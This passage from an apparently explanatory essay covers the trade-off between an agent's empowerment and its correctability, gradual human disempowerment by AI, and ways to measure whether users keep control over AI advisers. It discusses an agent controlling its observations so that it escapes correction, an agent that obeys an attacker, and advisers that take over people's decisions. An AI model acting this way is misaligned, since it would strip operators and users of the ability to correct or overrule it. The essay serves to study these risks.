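where 𝔈 is the agent's effective empowerment, 𝔓 is its plasticity, and |𝒜| and |𝒪| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. The two quantities are the two directions of a single exchange of information, and the exchange has a fixed capacity. If an agent uses all of it to control what it observes, its observations can't influence its actions.

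Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new by watching it. Each room in between offers a different balance of learning and control.

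People can correct an agent only if their instructions influence its actions, and the agent receives those instructions as observations. If it completely controlled its observations, it would also control which instructions it received. An agent therefore cannot have maximum empowerment over its observations and remain correctable through them.

Short of that extreme, the limit still allows an agent to have substantial empowerment and respond to instructions. For example, an agent with eight actions and eight observations has a limit of 3,000 bits over 1,000 steps, while an instruction to stop at a particular step, or not at all, carries at most 10 bits. The limit also applies only when both quantities cover the same periods, so an agent could listen for a while and then act. The theorem is a good reason not to maximise an agent's empowerment without restriction, but it doesn't show that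 correctable agents have to be weak.

High plasticity doesn't make an agent correctable either. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) trained agents to maximise approximately their plasticity. In a two-state world, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no effective empowerment. In a larger world, the agent could choose between a room where it moved freely and one where every action took it to a random place. It headed for the random room, which gave it more unpredictable events to react to. A correctable agent must respond to its operator's instructions in particular, but an agent that obeyed an attacker could have just as much plasticity.

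### Formal powers that decide little

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how whole societies might lose control without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies and states serve people partly in response to deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced most of that labour, governments would have less reason to respond to citizens, as in some states that live on oil revenue. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to advise on laws, write them and interpret them. People might even be richer but have far less say over what the economy produces. An empowerment measure would show this loss if it tracked voters' influence over policy, but might miss it if it tracked only their influence over who holds office. The incentives in this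 scenario are plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely the outcome is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules, and that disempowerment is permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence.

### What a measure would need

Detecting that an adviser has taken over someone's decisions requires a record of the advice as well as the actions, and an estimate of what the person would have done without the advice. The estimate has to date from before the person came to rely on the adviser. Oberman points out that unassisted skill declines with disuse. If the comparison were made a year later, the adviser might seem helpful because the person no longer knows how to manage alone.

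The advice also has to vary in quality. Suppose two people follow every good recommendation, and the adviser, with their consent, occasionally names a wrong button. After 20 such errors, one person has pressed the wrong button twice and the other 18 times. Their ordinary records might look almost identical, because the adviser is nearly always right. The test can tell them apart, but only if someone knows which button each person wanted.

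Acceptance rates alone are a poor measure of whether users retain control. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends examining whether users understood what a recommendation was for, considered real alternatives, and could decline or revise it. It also warns against treating correlation as causation. It describes a four-week study in which people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the kinds of use that the researchers assigned made no significant difference.

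Researchers would have to follow the same people over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports experiments in which participants found a chatbot more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, with each session, whichever version they had. This growing confidence could lead people to check its advice less, or it could mean that they had learned what the chatbot was good for. Asking them to work without it for a day would help to tell the difference. If the person at the panel could still find the button they wanted without the adviser, they could still take over from it.
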